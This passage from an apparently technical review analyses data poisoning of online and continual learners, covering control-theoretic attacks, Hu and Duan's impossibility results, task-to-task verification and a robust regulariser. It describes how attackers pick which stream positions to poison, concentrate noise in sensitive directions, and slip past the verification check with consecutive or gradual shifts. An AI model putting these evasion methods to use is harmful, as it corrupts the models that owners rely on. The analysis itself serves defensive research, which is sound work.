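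Kang, Wu and Wang refer readers to appendices for the experimental settings and examples of the attacks the search found, but the December 2025 version of the paper does not include those appendices. Without the perturbation budget, readers can't tell whether PGD and the searched attack were allowed equally large changes. Researchers replicating the work could check whether the attack is poisoning at all by saving the extractor and base prototypes before the first poisoned session, comparing them with the versions afterwards, and testing both models on the same unmodified images.

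## Which attacks can provably be defended against

The certificates for few-shot classifiers cover a single support set, but a guarantee for a continual learner has to hold over a sequence of updates, during which an attacker may attack repeatedly and adapt to the results. Theorists first worked out how much such an attacker could achieve, and more recently have studied when the learner can still reach the right answer.

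### Poisoning a stream as a control problem

Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, studied a linear classifier that takes one gradient step per example. Their attacker knows the whole stream in advance and can alter a fixed number of examples. Each alteration affects every later version of the model, so it matters which positions in the stream the attacker chooses. When only the final classifier mattered and the learning rate was constant or fell slowly, the attacks altered examples near the end. When the learning rate fell quickly, they altered examples near the start, where each step was still large, and did more damage. Wang and Chaudhuri suggested using an average of recent classifiers to keep a few examples from dominating, but did not test this.

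Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, took away the attacker's foresight. Their attacker sees each example only when it arrives. They treat the attack as a control problem, in which the state is the current model $\theta_t$ together with the incoming example $z_t$, and the action is the altered example $a_t$. The attacker minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\Big[\lambda\,g_{\text{model}}(\theta_t)+g_{\text{change}}(z_t,a_t)\Big].$$

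The first term measures how far the model is from what the attacker wants, the second penalizes changes to the example, and $\lambda$ balances them. The factor $\gamma < 1$ gives later steps less weight. At each step, the attacker plans many steps ahead, using past examples as a guide to future ones, but carries out only the first step before planning again.

In a test on a clustering algorithm, the total cost was 3,643 without an attack and 3,372 for a greedy attacker who minimised the cost of each step separately. The planning attacker's cost was 1,265, less than 1% above the 1,256 achieved by an attacker who knew the whole stream in advance. The planner did better than the greedy attacker because it made the large early changes needed to move the model, which the greedy attacker never made, and could then hold the model in place at low cost.

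Zhang and colleagues also prove an upper bound on how much the attacker loses by estimating the data distribution, but the bound is too loose to explain this result. With their discount factor of 0.99, it is informative only if the estimated distribution differs from the true one by less than about 0.01 in total.

In both papers, the learner follows a fixed rule and all the data come from one distribution. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) certifies robustness to attackers who adapt during online learning.

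### A game between attacker and learner

Hu and Duan let a continual learner respond to the attacker. At each task, the attacker chooses how to alter the data, and the learner chooses $H_t$, the matrix that sets how strongly the regularised update penalises changes to the model's previous weights. The learner succeeds if its excess risk, the amount by which its loss exceeds that of the best possible model, falls to zero as the number of tasks $T$ grows.

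The outcome depends partly on whether the attack is frequent, whether it is bounded and whether it is shifted. An attack is frequent if the number of poisoned tasks grows in proportion to $T$, and bounded if the limit $M$ on the expected squared change to one task grows more slowly than $T$. It is shifted if it moves the data in some direction on average. An attack without a shift only adds noise that averages to zero given everything the attacker knew when choosing it.

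| Frequency | Size | Shift | Does the learner converge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Bounded or unbounded | Yes | No guarantee |
| Frequent | Unbounded | No | No guarantee |
| Infrequent | Bounded or unbounded | Yes or no | Yes, if it checks each task against the one before |
| Frequent | Bounded | No | Yes, and a suitable regulariser speeds it up |

### The four cases in a running average

The simplest learner of this kind estimates one number. Each task $t$ supplies a noisy measurement $y_t$ of the true value, and the learner keeps the average of all the measurements so far:

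$$w_t=\frac{t-1}{t}\,w_{t-1}+\frac1t\,y_t.$$

This is the regularised update with $H_t=t-1$, up to a constant factor. The penalty grows with each task because the old estimate represents more and more data.

Suppose the attacker adds 5 to the measurement in 10% of tasks. After 1,000 tasks, the 100 poisoned measurements have added 500 to the sum, so the average is off by 0.5. It is still off by 0.5 after 10,000 tasks, and the error stays the same however many tasks follow. The attack is bounded, because it never adds more than 5 to a measurement, but it is frequent and always shifts the measurements in the same direction.

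If the attacker instead adds 100 to three measurements in 1,000 tasks, the average is off by 0.3. After 10,000 tasks, the error falls to 0.03. It doesn't shrink if the attacker can make the shifts grow in proportion to the number of tasks, for example to 1,000 each in a sequence of 10,000. In a sequence of only ten tasks, the same three shifts of 100 would leave an error of 30. A long-run guarantee is therefore of little use for a model that its owner updates only a few times.

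Zero-mean noise averages out if its variance is bounded. When the attacker adds noise with a standard deviation of 5 to every measurement, the resulting error has a standard deviation of about 0.16 after 1,000 tasks and 0.016 after 100,000. But if the noise's variance equals the number of tasks, the error's standard deviation stays at 1.

### Why a different penalty does not help

The impossibility proof of Hu and Duan uses this one-number problem, with a penalty the learner can choose freely. Let $c_t$ be the weight that the learner gives its old estimate at task $t$, and suppose the attacker adds the same amount $\Delta$ to every measurement. If $m_t$ is the expected error after task $t$, then

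$$m_T=\Delta+(m_0-\Delta)\prod_{t=1}^{T}c_t.$$

The product is the share of the starting estimate that remains after all $T$ updates. If it shrinks to zero, the starting estimate eventually has no effect and the learner's error settles at $\Delta$. If it doesn't, some of the starting error remains even without an attack. So any learner that adjusts to the data enough to reach the true value on clean data will also be shifted by poisoned data.

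For unbounded noise, the final estimate is a weighted average of the $T$ measurements. The weights add up to nearly 1 once the starting guess has little influence, so the sum of their squares is at least about $1/T$, a minimum that the running average achieves. If the noise has variance $M$ per task, the error therefore has variance of at least about $M/T$, which does not shrink to zero when $M$ grows as fast as $T$.

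The theorem proves only that bad cases exist for every such learner. The abstract's claim that no defence succeeds against these attacks is too broad, because some frequent shifted attacks are harmless. For example, if the attacker adds 5 in one task out of 20 and subtracts 5 in another, the running average ends up where it would have been without the attack.

The proof also covers only learners that use the regularised update. A learner that stored every measurement could take their median instead of their mean. With normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, and 10% of the measurements shifted by 5, the median would be off by about 0.14, compared with 0.5 for the mean. The median still wouldn't converge to the true value, but a larger shift would barely increase its error.

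### Checking each task against the one before

An attacker who poisons tasks infrequently may use very large shifts, so the learner needs to find and discard the poisoned tasks. Pawlak and colleagues' rollback defence is similar and flags a task if training on it changes the network too much. Hu and Duan point out that a large change in a single update may mean either that the new task is poisoned or that a clean task is correcting a model that earlier poison has damaged.

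Their defence, task-to-task verification, combines two consecutive updates so that the effect of everything before them cancels. In the running average, the score works out as

$$d_t=\big|\,t\,(w_t-w_{t-1})-(t-2)(w_{t-1}-w_{t-2})\,\big|=|y_t-y_{t-1}|.$$

The learner can thus recover the difference between two measurements from three stored estimates, without storing the measurements. Suppose the true value is 0 but earlier poison has left the average at 30 after nine tasks. Two clean measurements of 0 move it to 27 and then to about 24.5. Both changes look suspicious even though the score is 0. If the eleventh measurement is a poisoned 30, the average moves only from 27 to about 27.3. A test based on the size of the change would probably miss this, but the score is 30.

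When the model has many weights, matrices replace the factors $t$ and $t-2$, and the method compares only the directions it can measure from both tasks' data. A high score doesn't show which of the two tasks is poisoned, so the learner discards both and restores the model to its state before either task.

#### What the guarantee allows through

For linear regression, Hu and Duan prove that the final squared error is at most proportional to $K^2/(\epsilon T)$, where $K$ is the number of poisoned tasks and $\epsilon$ is the accepted probability of at least one false alarm in the whole sequence. They assume that every task has the same true weights and enough informative data, and that the attacker changes only the labels.

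The guarantee holds even if the learner misses some attacks. In the running average, with 1,000 tasks, a noise standard deviation of 1 and $\epsilon=5\%$, the alarm threshold is 200. Three well-separated shifts of 100 would go undetected and cause a squared error of 0.09, which is below the guaranteed limit of about 0.18. The threshold is this high because the proof makes no assumption about the shape of the noise. If the noise is known to be normally distributed, a threshold of about 6 would keep false alarms just as rare.

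The method seems to have a gap when an attacker shifts several neighbouring tasks by the same amount, because the score then cancels the poison too. Suppose the attacker adds 1,000 to three measurements in a row:

1. The first one sets off an alarm, and the learner discards it along with the clean measurement before it.
2. In the algorithm as printed, the learner then has no stored pair of models with which to check the second measurement straight away.
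3. The third agrees with the second, so both pass.
4. The next clean measurement sets off another alarm, but the learner goes back only to the model that includes the second poisoned measurement.

According to the proof, a large change to one task would be detectable by comparing it with the next task. The proof does not appear to cover an attacker who changes the next task to match. Comparing with several earlier tasks might catch this attack, but would require more storage.

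### Making the model less sensitive

Discarding tasks doesn't help when nearly all of them are poisoned. When the noise is frequent but bounded, the learner has to train on the poisoned data and choose $H_t$ to limit the damage.

A model's weights can change in many directions, and a task's data usually carry more information about some directions than others. Let $\gamma_j$ measure the information about direction $j$, and let $\lambda_j$ be the strength of the penalty in that direction. In linear regression on $n_t$ examples, noise in the labels affects direction $j$ in proportion to

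$$s_j=\frac{\gamma_j}{n_t\,(\lambda_j+\gamma_j)^2}.$$

An attacker who knows these values puts the whole noise budget into the direction where $s_j$ is largest. The defence raises the penalty in the most sensitive directions until they are equally sensitive, so the attacker gains nothing by choosing one of them over another. A higher penalty also slows learning, so the defence raises it only in directions where the benefit outweighs the slower learning.

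Hu and Duan compare their defence with the regulariser that is best without an attack, which is equivalent to EWC in this setting. The least informative direction determines how much error the attack adds under EWC, whereas under the new defence the added error depends on an average over the protected directions. For example, suppose one direction has 100 times as much information as another and both contribute equally to the current error. If the attacker's noise is much larger than the ordinary noise, the bound on the damage is about 30 times lower with the new defence than with EWC.

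Both bounds shrink in proportion to $1/T$, so the paper's "fast convergence" is the same rate with a smaller constant. The comparison also assumes that the protected directions stay the same and that each one's share of the error stabilizes. According to the paper's formulas, informative directions are learned faster when the attacker distributes the noise optimally. The weak directions would then account for a growing share of the error, and the advantage might not last over a long sequence.

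### The experiments

The tests with real images use CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10. For CIFAR-100, Hu and Duan use a pretrained vision transformer to turn each image into 768 numbers, and train only a final linear layer. For CIFAR-10, they train a small convolutional network from scratch. They shuffle each dataset's 50,000 training images and divide them into 100 tasks of 500. Every task is therefore a random sample from the same set of classes, which matches the theory but is much easier than class-incremental learning.

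In the infrequent attack, the attacker poisons ten randomly chosen tasks. The baselines are EWC and an iCaRL-style replay learner that stores five exemplars per class for CIFAR-100 and ten for CIFAR-10. The learner with task-to-task verification treats a score as suspicious if it exceeds 2.5 times the average of the previous five scores. This is a practical alarm rule, and the guarantee covers a different threshold.

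The method detected all ten poisoned tasks on both datasets. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy stayed close to that of an unattacked learner, while EWC and iCaRL learned more slowly. Hu and Duan show accuracy only as curves, so the differences are hard to quantify, and they do not report how many false alarms occurred. Ten alarms could make the learner lose up to 20 tasks, which does little harm when every task covers the same classes but more in class-incremental learning.

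The attack on CIFAR-100 was also easy to spot, because the attacker added 10 to all 768 numbers for every image in a poisoned task. Someone who can only supply images has no direct way to do this. The ten attacked tasks were chosen at random from 100, which gave only about a 7% chance of three attacked tasks in a row, so the experiment hardly tests the gap described above.

In the frequent attack, the attacker adds noise to every CIFAR-100 task with a budget of $M=2{,}000$. The total squared change in one task of the shifted attack was 38.4 million, about 19,000 times that budget. Under the frequent attack, the robust regulariser learned faster and lost less accuracy than EWC. It also beat EWC in a test on artificial data with eight weights, ten tasks and 500 simulated attacks, but ten tasks are few for testing a long-run result.

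iCaRL did better than EWC when ten tasks were poisoned and much worse when all of them were. Hu and Duan explain the first result by the clean exemplars in its memory and the second by its lack of a penalty, which makes it more sensitive to the attack. Its memory may be part of the reason in both cases, since a learner that sees only poisoned tasks has no clean examples to store.

In the noise attack, the attacker must know the current model and data well enough to calculate the most sensitive direction. An attacker without that knowledge would probably do less damage, so a guarantee against the stronger attacker is useful. The impossibility result for shifted attacks doesn't depend on such knowledge, because its attacker adds the same number every time.

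### Attacks that look like genuine change

If an attacker adds 5 to every measurement of a true value of 0, the learner receives the same data as it would if the true value were 5 and nobody had interfered. No learner that has only these data can give the right answer in both cases, whether it uses replay, medians or regularisation.

A minority of poisoned tasks is easier to defend against only if the learner can assume that the clean tasks resemble one another. The median in the earlier example relies on this assumption, and task-to-task verification relies on a similar one. But continual learners exist largely because data change. Suppose the sensor readings in one of NIST's industrial plants rise by 5 after the plant replaces a pump. An intrusion detector that rejects the change will raise false alarms. If an attacker caused the same rise, a detector that accepts it may miss the attack.

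An attacker can also introduce the shift gradually. Adding 0.1 more at each task produces a shift of 5 after 50 tasks. Neighbouring measurements still differ by only 0.1 on average, far less than the noise, which has a standard deviation of 1. A stricter threshold would catch more of these attacks but would also reject more genuine changes.

To tell a real change from poisoning, the owner needs information the attacker does not control. For example, maintenance records could confirm that a plant replaced a pump, and a second set of sensors could show whether the readings really rose. A small set of trusted, recent test data could do the same for an image classifier. Old test data are less useful because they can't show whether a change is real.
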